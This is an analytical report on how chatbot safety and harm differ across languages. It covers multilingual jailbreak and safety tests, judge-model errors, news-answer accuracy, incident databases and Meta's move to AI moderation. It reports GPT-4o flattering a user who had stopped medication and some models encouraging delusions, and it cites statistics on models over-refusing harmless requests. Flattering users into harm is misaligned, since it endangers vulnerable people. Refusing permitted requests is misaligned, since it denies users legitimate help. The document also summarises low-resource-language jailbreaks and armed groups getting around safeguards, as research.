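Other studies from 2025 and 2026 support the expected pattern. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B gave no harmful answers to 75 requests in English. It gave between 5 and 8 in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 35 out of 375 in total (9.3%). If the true English rate were also 9.3%, the chance of getting no harmful answers in 75 requests would be less than one in a thousand. The differences among the other five languages are too small to rank them.

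Welo Data (2025), a company that sells multilingual training data, compared ten models across 79 languages and reported that safety in English did not reliably carry over to other languages. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), English was the safest language for every model, including DeepSeek's, although the overall differences between languages could have been due to chance. That result conflicts with Stanford's finding that all four DeepSeek configurations were least safe in English.

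Oppong and colleagues' study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili seems to disagree most strongly with the Stanford results, since the English refusal signal mostly disappeared in those languages. The models could clearly tell harmful requests from safe ones in English, so the result was not due to a missing English signal.

The results also depended heavily on the model. In Swahili, Llama kept about 27% of the English signal, while the figures for two other open models, Mistral and Qwen, were −7% and −1%. A negative figure means that harmful requests in Swahili shifted the model's internal state slightly away from the English refusal signal. Swahili data was equally scarce for all three models, so the language alone can't explain the difference.

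The two studies may disagree largely because they tested different models and languages. Oppong and colleagues studied signals inside small open models, while Zhang and colleagues counted harmful answers from commercial models, whose makers may have done more safety training in languages other than English. Apart from English, the only language both studies tested was Swahili.

### Government tests in ten languages

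Government AI safety institutes ran a joint test that relied on native speakers. Singapore led it, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Human annotators judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

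The gaps between languages were modest, with every language within about 10 to 15% of the English result. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Languages with plentiful data, such as Japanese and Mandarin, also lagged behind English, so a shortage of data was not the only cause.

Results differed by type of harm. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages, with one scoring about 8 points lower in English than in its best language and the other about 14 points lower. Both models were weakest at resisting deliberate attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to these attempts were acceptable.

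In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. One of the models officially supports only English, but the report doesn't identify which results belong to which model, so readers can't check whether the models were safer in languages they officially support.

The test is limited because both models are now old, most languages had few annotators, and the published results come from a single run.

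### When the judge makes mistakes

Language models are less reliable judges in some languages than in others. Vij and colleagues compared an automatic judge with human annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and no more than 5% in the other four languages. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the judge accepted because of the warning.

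In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), two automatic judges agreed on 90% to 97% of answers in English, Chinese, Italian and Thai. In six other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Nepali, their agreement averaged about 72%.

This is a form of detection bias, because the tool that judges the answers may have had as little safety work in a given language as the model being tested. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers out of 1,000 in both English and Nepali. In English, the judge catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 5 safe answers, so the measured rate is 10%, which is correct. In Nepali, it catches 60 and wrongly flags 10, so the measured rate is 7%. The model then looks safer in Nepali, although it gave harmful answers equally often in both languages. If the judge still caught 60 but wrongly flagged 100 safe Nepali answers, the measured rate would be 16%.

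Garbled answers cause a similar problem. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The models refused only 9% of requests in Yoruba for hateful or abusive language, probably because they often didn't understand them. A meaningless reply is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so Yoruba looks dangerous if researchers count refusals and safe if they count harmful answers. The institutes gave their annotators a separate label for these replies, and Zhang and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

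### Bad translations and harmless questions

Translation errors can make a harmful request harmless. Native speakers checked 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations that Zhang and colleagues used and found notable problems in 11%. In one case, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". These errors explain some of the most extreme values of τ but only about 1% of its overall variation, so better translations would leave most of the differences between languages in place.

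Some of the requests were hardly dangerous even in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model that refuses to answer is still scored as safe.

Few safety tests measure this kind of overcaution. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 27 sets of safety tests, nearly all multilingual or in a language other than English. Only five systematically measured how often a system rejects harmless requests or flags harmless content. One of the five, LinguaSafe, found that Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was also more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous. Another found that filters designed to block unusual text stopped 87% of harmless questions in Bengali.

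Weak language coverage can make chatbots too permissive or too strict, as it did with Facebook's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew. A low rate of harmful responses in a neglected language could mean that the model is safe, that it refuses too much, or that it can't understand the question.

### Harms that translated tests leave out

Even a perfectly translated request can be a poor safety test. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests from the Stanford study that had extreme values of τ, and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to American racial slurs. A test translated from English also omits dangers that its writers never thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which an open OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

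Tests written for a particular country can find many more failures. ChatGPT gave harmful answers 53% of the time on FLAMES, a Chinese test that combines local values with indirect questions, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese tests. All three were in Chinese, so the difference came from the questions. On IndoSafety, a test for Indonesia, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave harmful answers much more often in everyday Indonesian or in regional languages such as Javanese. Of the 27 sets of tests that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 18 did not account for dialects or mixed languages.

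Most of these tests examine models without their filters, which can have gaps of their own. The open filter WildGuard scored 79% in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and 2% in Tamil, which is also spoken there, on a scale where 100% means perfect detection of harmful content. Developers of some newer filters claim to cover as many as 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that much of the filters' multilingual training data is machine-translated from English. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether safety gaps come from models, filters or both. Without knowing the source of a gap, a company can end up spending money on the wrong component.

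Writing local tests is expensive. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset for 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. Another project paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its material to 28 languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses a cheaper approach, generating culturally adapted training and test material in 60 languages from templates.

Mustafa and Wu found that the languages with the most native-written safety tests, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tend to have dedicated institutional support. Such tests are largely missing for the Indigenous languages of the Americas and for the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa. Existing tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an investment gap makes chatbots less safe in a language such as Quechua.

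## Chatbot errors and harm in everyday use

Researchers test chatbot safety with requests chosen for being dangerous. Most people ask chatbots about ordinary things, such as the news, an illness or a legal form, and a wrong answer can hurt them without breaking any safety rule. If spending gaps predict harm, wrong answers and injuries should both be more common in languages that get little safety work. Some evidence supports this for wrong answers. The record of injuries suggests the opposite, since most of the worst known cases come from the United States. But that record depends on news coverage and lawsuits, which are less common in many poorer countries.

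### News questions in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest comparisons of chatbots' everyday answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake and whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator. Four broadcasters asked them in English, and the other 18 translated them. In every prompt, the broadcaster also told the chatbot to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

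Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The table shows how much this varied between 23 sets of answers, each from one broadcaster in one language. (Finland's broadcaster tested both Finnish and Swedish.)

| Significant problem | All answers | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sources missing or not supporting the answer | 31% | 14% | 51% |
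| Inaccuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Too little context | 14% | 4% | 24% |

EBU says on its page for the study that chatbots misrepresent the news "no matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested". Every set of answers contained serious errors, but the error rates varied too widely for chance alone to explain. With only about 120 answers per set, nearly all the sets would fall between about 36% and 54% if the true rate were 45% everywhere.

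Language is only one possible reason for these differences. Journalists at some broadcasters may have judged more strictly than those at others, despite efforts to make them apply the same standard. Chatbots can also read some broadcasters' websites more easily than others. The EBU warned that it had not designed the study to compare languages or explain the differences between them. The choice of chatbot mattered at least as much, with significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers and 30% of Perplexity's.

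Two details suggest that English speakers got better service. Chatbots linked to sources more often when they answered in English, which makes errors easier to catch. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked for answers based on its own website, most of the chatbots used English-language summaries instead.

Answers could also change with the place or language of the question. Donald Trump's trade war was mainly against Canada and Mexico in ChatGPT's answer to Canada's French-language broadcaster, but mainly against the European Union in Perplexity's answer to a Belgian broadcaster. Because the chatbots were different, the example doesn't prove that language or location made the difference.

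The chatbots refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full study, which included extra questions on local news. A user in any of the 14 languages could therefore expect an answer, even if the chatbot could not give a good one.

The study gives no evidence about the languages with the largest investment gaps. Of its 14 languages, all but Georgian are official somewhere in western, northern or central Europe or in Ukraine, and none comes from Africa or South Asia. Error rates can also change quickly. At the BBC, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly. If the same languages had the worst results each time, with different journalists judging the answers, language would be a more convincing explanation for their results.

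Election answers matter more than most news answers because a voter who gets the wrong date or rule may lose the chance to vote. One study found that Copilot's election safeguards activated far more often in English than in Greek, but it did not measure how often voters received false information.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

More than 987 million people use chatbots, according to Stuff (2026). The World Bank estimated in 2025 that over 40% of ChatGPT's web traffic came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. India has about 100 million weekly users. Kenya had the highest adoption as a share of internet users. Chatbot use is therefore already high in countries where many people speak languages that get little safety work.

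These figures are by country, not language. A Kenyan who writes to ChatGPT in English gets the English safeguards, even if the company has spent nothing on Swahili. Other users mix languages in one message, and safety tests rarely cover this. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes one such mix, Hindi and English.

Poor answers may also reduce people's exposure to chatbot errors by discouraging use. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) suggests that someone who asks for an email in Tamil and gets a muddled draft may decide the tool isn't worth the trouble. People who give up on a chatbot lose its benefits but also avoid being misled by it. The languages with the worst answers could then have fewer injuries than a forecast based on error rates would suggest.

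People who keep using chatbots may rely on them more where other help is scarce. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about how they used language models in law, education and journalism. Those in Africa, Asia, South America and the Middle East tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were more cautious. Where institutions were short of staff or money, people had begun to use models in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists.

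Interviewees in the first group were also more positive about the technology, because it gave people help they might not otherwise have had. In Singapore's small claims tribunals, where nobody has a lawyer, a chatbot explains how to file documents. A wrong explanation could make someone lose a valid claim. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, so heavy reliance doesn't always come from poverty. The interviews also can't establish how common heavy reliance is, because they covered only 56 people in 24 countries, or two or three per country.

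Some organisations build this reliance into public services. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight AI systems used in seven countries and 18 languages, in fields such as health care, law and farming. A farmer or patient who depends on such a system may have no easy way to check its advice.

The same error rate can be much more dangerous where people rely more on chatbots. Suppose people in each of two countries ask a chatbot a million questions about their health, and 5% of the answers are dangerously wrong. In the first country, doctors and pharmacists correct 90% of these errors before anyone acts on them. In the second, where clinics are far away, they correct only 50% in time.

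| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Corrected in time | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| Not corrected | 5,000 | 25,000 |

The second country has five times as many uncorrected errors, although the chatbot is equally accurate in both. If the company halved the error rate in the second country, 12,500 dangerous errors would still go uncorrected, more than twice as many as in the first. A company could therefore spend more per user in the second country and still see more harm there.

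OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Digital Watch's *Rare but real, mental health risks at ChatGPT scale*. If the share were the same in India, that would be about 150,000 people a week. South First's *ChatGPT linked to US teen's suicide* quotes Indian specialists who fear that the danger could be greater in India than in the United States because so many Indian adolescents die by suicide. A report by the Indian Governance and Policy Project, summarised in ThePrint's *AI chatbots can't handle vulnerability* (2026), found that chatbots handle crises poorly even though many users in distress turn to them first.

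### What incident databases record

A forecaster who wants to know where chatbots have hurt people might start with a public list of AI failures. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, whose staff collect cases by hand from the news (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). Another, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

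Both record very little from Africa. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, calculated Africa's share of the cases from February 2020 to July 2026:

| | Africa's share |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | about 4.2% |
| OECD monitor | about 1.3% |
| World population | about 18% |

The two databases' counts for Africa over the same years differ by a factor of three, so the number of recorded cases evidently depends a great deal on where the compilers look and what they count. Africa's low figures therefore may not mean that it is one of the safest places in the world to use AI. It would also be fairer to compare cases with the number of chatbot users than with population, because a smaller share of Africans are online.

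AI incident databases have drawn mainly on news in English. The AI Incident Database at first held only English reports, but it now indexes other languages and scans African news sources and fact-checking services. For automatic detection of incidents, the OECD has described a news service that processes more than 150,000 English articles a day, but *Event Registry data* gives no comparable figure for Swahili or Amharic. Research that compares countries can have the same limit. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examined coverage of AI risks in six countries, including India and South Africa, but only in English articles.

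Language is only the last of several barriers to reporting a chatbot harm. Someone first has to connect the injury with the chatbot, and then a journalist has to hear about it. Even in a rich English-speaking country this can take months. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer, describes Jim, an English sign-maker who had a psychotic episode in 2025 after long conversations with Grok. His doctors took months to link the two. Jim learned of similar cases only when his new phone showed him an article about a support group, The Human Line. A patient who reads only Tigrinya would be much less likely to come across such an article, and so would the patient's doctor.

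The effect of these filters multiplies. The next table gives invented figures for two countries in which chatbots seriously harm 1,000 people each.

| | Rich, English-speaking | Poorer, low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Someone links the harm to a chatbot | 20% | 5% |
| A news outlet then reports it | 20% | 10% |
| The database finds the report | 90% | 20% |
| Cases recorded | 36 | 1 |

A forecaster who checked a prediction against the database would conclude that the first country had 36 times as much harm as the second. Translating more news would help with only the last filter. Even if the database included 90% of the reports in both countries, it would record only four or five cases in the second.

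The recorded African cases fit this explanation. Most are deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are relatively easy to discover. Iradukunda argues that diffuse harms, and those inside less visible institutions, are more likely to go unrecorded. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, gives the example of a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers. A single rejected loan doesn't make the news, and fewer courts, regulators and reporters can notice the pattern.

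The gap in the record is equally consistent with a high or a low rate of harm in Africa, so the databases cannot confirm or refute the prediction.

### Errors and injuries outside English

The clearest documented failures outside English come from medicine. *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (Jordan News, 2026) reports that machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous pesticides". The report summarises Rina Chandran's article on how AI safety work neglects users outside the West, *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Rest of World, 2026).

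Orembo reports that a UN scientific panel has cited a similar confusion between antibiotics and insecticides. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* records another example, from speakers at the launch of a research network on AI safety in Africa, Asia and Latin America. An AI model had translated "waters have broken", a sign that a woman is in labour, as "thrown away water". A health worker who relied on that translation might not realise that the patient needed help.

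These cases fit the prediction well, because the errors involve neglected languages and could plausibly kill someone. But researchers found these errors, and none of the accounts includes a patient known to have been harmed.

Misuse by armed groups is more directly linked to physical harm. A July 2026 report found that Boko Haram, a jihadist group active around Lake Chad, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek extensively. According to Iradukunda, its members got around the models' safeguards and used the models to plan attacks and to design and repair weapons. Little safety work covers Hausa and Kanuri, two of the region's main languages, but Iradukunda's account doesn't establish that the group used either language to get past the safeguards. The region's armed conflict explains this case at least as well as the limited safety work in those languages.

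In March 2026 two young women killed themselves in Surat, in western India, and police said both had asked ChatGPT about suicide. A month later a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon took his own life, and his parents sued OpenAI. These cases show that the most serious harms also occur well outside rich English-speaking countries. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that weaker safeguards in Gujarati or Arabic contributed.

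### Most of the worst known cases are American

Deaths and psychiatric crises are the gravest injuries in the record that people attribute directly to a chatbot's answers. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026), researchers in Montreal searched Google News and found 71 articles about 36 such cases. Of these articles, 51 (72%) concerned cases in the United States, 10 in Canada and one in the United Kingdom. The location was unknown or missing for the rest.

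The United States has a much smaller share of the world's chatbot users. A Pew survey cited in *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a Virginia state publication, found that about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots. That is roughly 150 million people, or 15% of the worldwide total. The US and worldwide totals may define use differently, but the gap between 15% and 72% is too large for that to matter much.

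Most of these cases occurred in English, which gets the most safety work, so a forecast that the worst harm would appear where companies spend least on safety would have missed them.

However, the search made an American majority likely. Chung and colleagues kept only articles in English and French, and more than two-thirds came from American outlets. Five articles came from outlets in France, but the researchers coded none of the 71 articles as describing a case in France. Reporters also learn about cases and get chat transcripts from lawsuits. The researchers had information on legal action for 45 articles, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit.

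The articles are also weak evidence of what caused the crises. Only one relied mainly on police or medical records, and only four mentioned other possible explanations, such as an earlier illness. Stuff, which published an article by one of the researchers, notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such harms occur.

Even so, some of the American and British cases involved a weakness that better language coverage would not have fixed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o more agreeable. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, the model praised them for standing up for themselves. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Pulitzer Center reports that by April 2026 there were 12 ongoing lawsuits over GPT-4o, though some may concern other versions of the model.

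The model handled English well, but OpenAI had trained it to please its users. The usual safeguards are designed to detect a moment of crisis, while a delusion can grow over weeks of friendly conversation. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher in New York, tested how five models responded as a simulated user became steadily more delusional. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro encouraged the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not, and their responses became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and a forecaster comparing safety budgets by language would have had no reason to expect them to differ in this way.

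Safety work in English can also protect people who speak other languages. If the behaviour Nicholls found carries over to other languages, the newer models should have made conversations safer in Hindi and Arabic too. Otherwise, users of those languages may still face the danger older models posed, in places where fewer people would report it.

### Data that could settle the question

OpenAI already has some of the figures needed for a proper comparison. In October 2025 it estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If it published the share for each language, along with how often ChatGPT responded safely, outsiders could check whether users of neglected languages fared worse. But OpenAI has not disclosed how it detects these signs. If its software detects them less reliably in Amharic than in English, the figures will understate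 the share of Amharic speakers who show them.

Companies have little obligation to measure how chatbot errors and harms vary by language and country. Olofsson (2026) writes in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* that, in April 2026, no major jurisdiction required AI developers to show that a high-risk system worked equally well in all the languages of the people it served. None of the companies that Popken and Raman interviewed said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once. The EBU has asked developers to regularly publish their error rates by language and market, which would cover wrong answers but not necessarily other harms.

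Measuring injuries would require data from outside the companies. Hospitals in several countries could ask every patient admitted with psychosis or after a suicide attempt about chatbot use, including the language and the product. The count would then no longer depend on whether a family found a lawyer or an English-speaking reporter. Comparing the answers with surveys of the general population would show whether chatbot users were overrepresented among these patients, and by how much in each language. It would not prove that chatbots caused the harm, because people who are already unwell may use them more often.

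## Meta's replacement of moderators with AI in 2026

The earlier cases concern past harm, but Meta is still replacing human moderators with language models. A forecaster can therefore predict the effects in each language now and check them later. The OECD classes the change as a hazard, not an incident, in its incident monitor entry *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), because the news coverage described no actual harm.

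### What Meta cut and announced

The cuts began in 2025, when Meta stopped using third-party fact-checkers in the United States and ended much of its proactive moderation. That year, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after its contract to moderate for Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of them had already started legal action, claiming that their pay depended on their language and origin. A union is now asking a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation.

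In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta had paid firms such as Accenture to supply reviewers and was testing tools built on large language models. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* noted that Meta did not say how many of its thousands of contractors would lose their work. Meta promised to deploy the new systems only once they consistently beat its current methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

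Meta then laid off about 8,000 of its own staff, a tenth of its workforce, on 20 May and left 6,000 vacancies unfilled (OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026)). VCPost (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that the cuts reached the integrity teams, which remove harmful content and hate speech. Neither report gives the number of integrity staff who left or the languages they worked in.

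The best-known figure, 90%, comes from a Financial Times report in June. According to heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Some later accounts omit the limit to certain types. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, for example, describes a plan to replace 90% of all moderation. If those types made up, say, 40% of the work and AI's share of the rest stayed at half, AI would handle 66% overall.

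Meta's replacement of moderators with AI could still slow down. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, Meta considered shrinking many teams across the company by as much as 60% and giving their work to AI agents, but abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short.

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The two figures use different units, so they don't show how many languages Meta has added. The 98% may also include Quechua speakers who are covered only because they also speak Spanish. If six billion people are online, the remaining 2% are 120 million people.

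Even the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, misread the claim. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, their response to the announcement, they took it to mean 98% of the languages that people online speak, which would be far more languages. They asked Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. On 1 October the Board opened an inquiry into language models in moderation, described in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), and asked the public for research on low-resource languages and ways to audit the systems. The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's system, so it may know more about the system's accuracy than outsiders do.

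### Why head counts stop being informative

When people review posts, the number of moderators who read a language limits how many posts in that language Meta can check. One language model can review posts in every language it was trained on, and Meta says it can add capacity in any of them as needed. A fall in the number of Tamil moderators could therefore mean either that Tamil speakers have lost protection or that software is doing the same work better.

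Comparing each language's staffing with English doesn't solve the problem. If Meta cut its moderators by 90% in every language, the ratios to English would stay the same, even if protection improved in Spanish and collapsed in Amharic.

Spending on particular languages still matters, but it shifts to less visible work, which includes writing and labeling test posts in the local language, tracking new code words and hearing appeals. This work costs little compared with the wages of thousands of moderators, so a company could neglect a language without noticeably changing its total budget. The most useful measure of investment becomes the system's accuracy in each language, meaning the share of harmful posts it catches and the share of harmless posts it removes.

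Meta has published neither. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that, in the company's own tests, its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. An average like this can hide a decline in accuracy in small languages. Suppose 95% of decisions concern large languages and 5% concern small ones, and reviewers made errors equally often in both. If errors fall by 16% in the large languages and rise by 44% in the small ones, total errors still fall by 13%.

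Human reviewers are also a low standard of comparison in some languages. Facebook's reviewers got 90% of one set of Egyptian Arabic posts wrong. Meta trained its models partly on past human decisions, so the models may have learned some of the same mistakes. The 13% figure might not describe the system now in use, since Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark.

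The results in Meta's March announcement mostly concern fraud and sexual solicitation. In one test, AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In another, it reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Meta gave no results for hate speech or incitement, where local language use matters more. Employees quoted by the Financial Times said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked good measures of their performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

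### What is known about accuracy

Open moderation models, which anyone can download, give some idea of what to expect. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, PolyGuard's developers claim that it covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard's developers claim 119. Much of the training data is translated from English, so a language can count as covered even if none of its speakers wrote any of the examples.

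The same study tested five open systems, from a simple keyword list to two recent multilingual moderation models, in 11 languages. It used pairs of posts that contain the same word but use it differently. "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while another post uses "queer" as an insult. The researchers compared each system with individual native speakers on how well they separated harmful posts from harmless ones. The system did worse in 51 of the 55 comparisons (one per system in each language).

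More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved. These were not Meta's systems, but the result gives reason to doubt that a better model will automatically help speakers of every language.

The study also found that if a company reports only wrongful removals, the language its system handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated. A system that can't detect abuse in a language may flag almost nothing, so it makes few wrongful removals.

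Translated data is a weak substitute for local data, according to the 22 experts interviewed for *Think Outside the Data*, some of whom had worked on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Kenyan researchers found that Google Translate favoured an outdated form of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, over newer forms. Tanzanian researchers found that it favoured Kenyan Sheng over standard Tanzanian Swahili. For Quechua, companies relied on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which contain few modern insults.

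Other errors came from how software processes words. Tamil, Swahili and Quechua build long words by adding parts to a root, so one root can produce thousands of forms. One program that reduced words to their roots turned a Tamil word for "nipples", common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", and the harassment went undetected. Modern language models don't usually do this, but they do split text into pieces, and the experts thought developers had designed this step mainly for English.

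Code words also change faster than training data. During the violence around Kenya's 2007 election, people used *madoadoa* ("spots") to incite hatred. Before the 2022 election, they used a phrase from a popular song instead. Training a model on decisions about the old word would not teach it to flag the song. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against antisemitism, gave the Oversight Board an English example in which users write a juice box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The pun disappears in most translations, so translating English data would not teach a model the equivalent puns in Swahili.

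Researchers outside the companies could collect such examples, but platforms have made this harder. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, and Meta, X and Reddit have all blocked programs that copy posts from their sites. Small firms told the interviewers that large companies wanted their datasets only if the data was free. A Quechua linguist said Google had proposed that her group work as volunteers.

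### How one model could help small languages

Even a mediocre model might protect speakers of small languages better than the old system did. Before anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, according to a consultancy hired by Meta and cited by APC. In 2024 in India, a much larger market, Meta approved 14 of 22 test advertisements that insulted Muslims or called for killing them, and 3 more after small changes.

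A handful of people can review only a small fraction of what users post. As a rough example, suppose users write a million posts a day in a language with four reviewers, who each check 800. The reviewers see 3,200 posts, or about 0.3%. If user reports lead them to 10% of the harmful posts, they can remove at most that 10%, even if they never make a mistake. A language model that reads every post and recognises 30% of the harmful ones would remove three times as many.

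AI could help most at the start of a crisis. Harmful posts can multiply within days, while Facebook used to need about a year to build a classifier for a new language. A company can't hire and train reviewers that quickly either, but it can run a model on more posts within hours. Despite their concerns, the Oversight Board's co-chairs list better moderation in low-resource languages among the possible benefits of AI moderation.

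But a model that checks every post can also make a mistake on any of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts in the example, it removes almost 10,000 a day, and the four reviewers would need three days to recheck one day's removals. If Meta has let those reviewers go, nobody is left to read users' appeals.

The argument for AI is therefore strongest where users previously had almost no protection. It is weaker in a language such as Arabic, where Meta had many reviewers and in late 2024 began sending posts to those likely to know the dialect. Replacing these reviewers could undo that recent improvement.

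### A forecast for three invented languages

The next table applies the earlier formula, harm = exposure × hazard × (1 − protection), to incitement in three languages. All the numbers are invented. "Before" means before Meta's change, and "after" means once language models make 90% of the decisions moderators used to make.

The first language is standardised, has plenty of data and is spoken in a country at peace. The second has many dialects and is spoken in a region with some conflict. The third is small, has almost no moderators and is spoken in a country at war.

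| | Standardised language | Language with many dialects | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million potential encounters a month) | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Hazard (country at peace = 1) | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Protection before | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Protection after | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Expected harm before | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| **Expected harm after** | **15** | **36** | **28** |
| Harmless posts removed per 10,000, before | 20 | 50 | 1 |
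| Harmless posts removed per 10,000, after | 15 | 90 | 30 |

The change shifts the highest expected harm from the small language to the language with many dialects, where harm rises by 20%. Total harm falls by 10%, from 88 to 79, so Meta could truthfully report an improvement despite that rise.

Under this forecast, missed incitement and wrongful removals should both become rarer in the standardised language and more common in the language with many dialects, where the model confuses harmless and harmful uses of the same words. Speakers of the small language should see less incitement but many more wrongful removals, because almost nobody removed anything before.

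The least certain number is the model's protection in the small language, because nobody may have tested it there. The ranking depends on it:

| Protection in the small language after the change | Expected harm | Rank among the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no improvement) | 38 | 1st |
| 0.10 | 36 | Tied for 1st |
| 0.30 (forecast) | 28 | 2nd |
| 0.50 | 20 | 2nd |

Protection below 0.10 would return the small language to first place. A worse war could do the same. If its hazard doubled to 16, expected harm would be 56 with the forecast protection and 40 with protection of 0.50. A forecaster who is unsure about the war should therefore be unsure about the ranking, even with good information on Meta's software.

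The leaked estimates of Facebook's removal rates suggest another possibility, that protection was already below 0.05 in all three languages and will stay there. Expected harm would then be close to 60 in the language with many dialects, 50 in the standardised one and 40 in the small one, and replacing the moderators would hardly change it.

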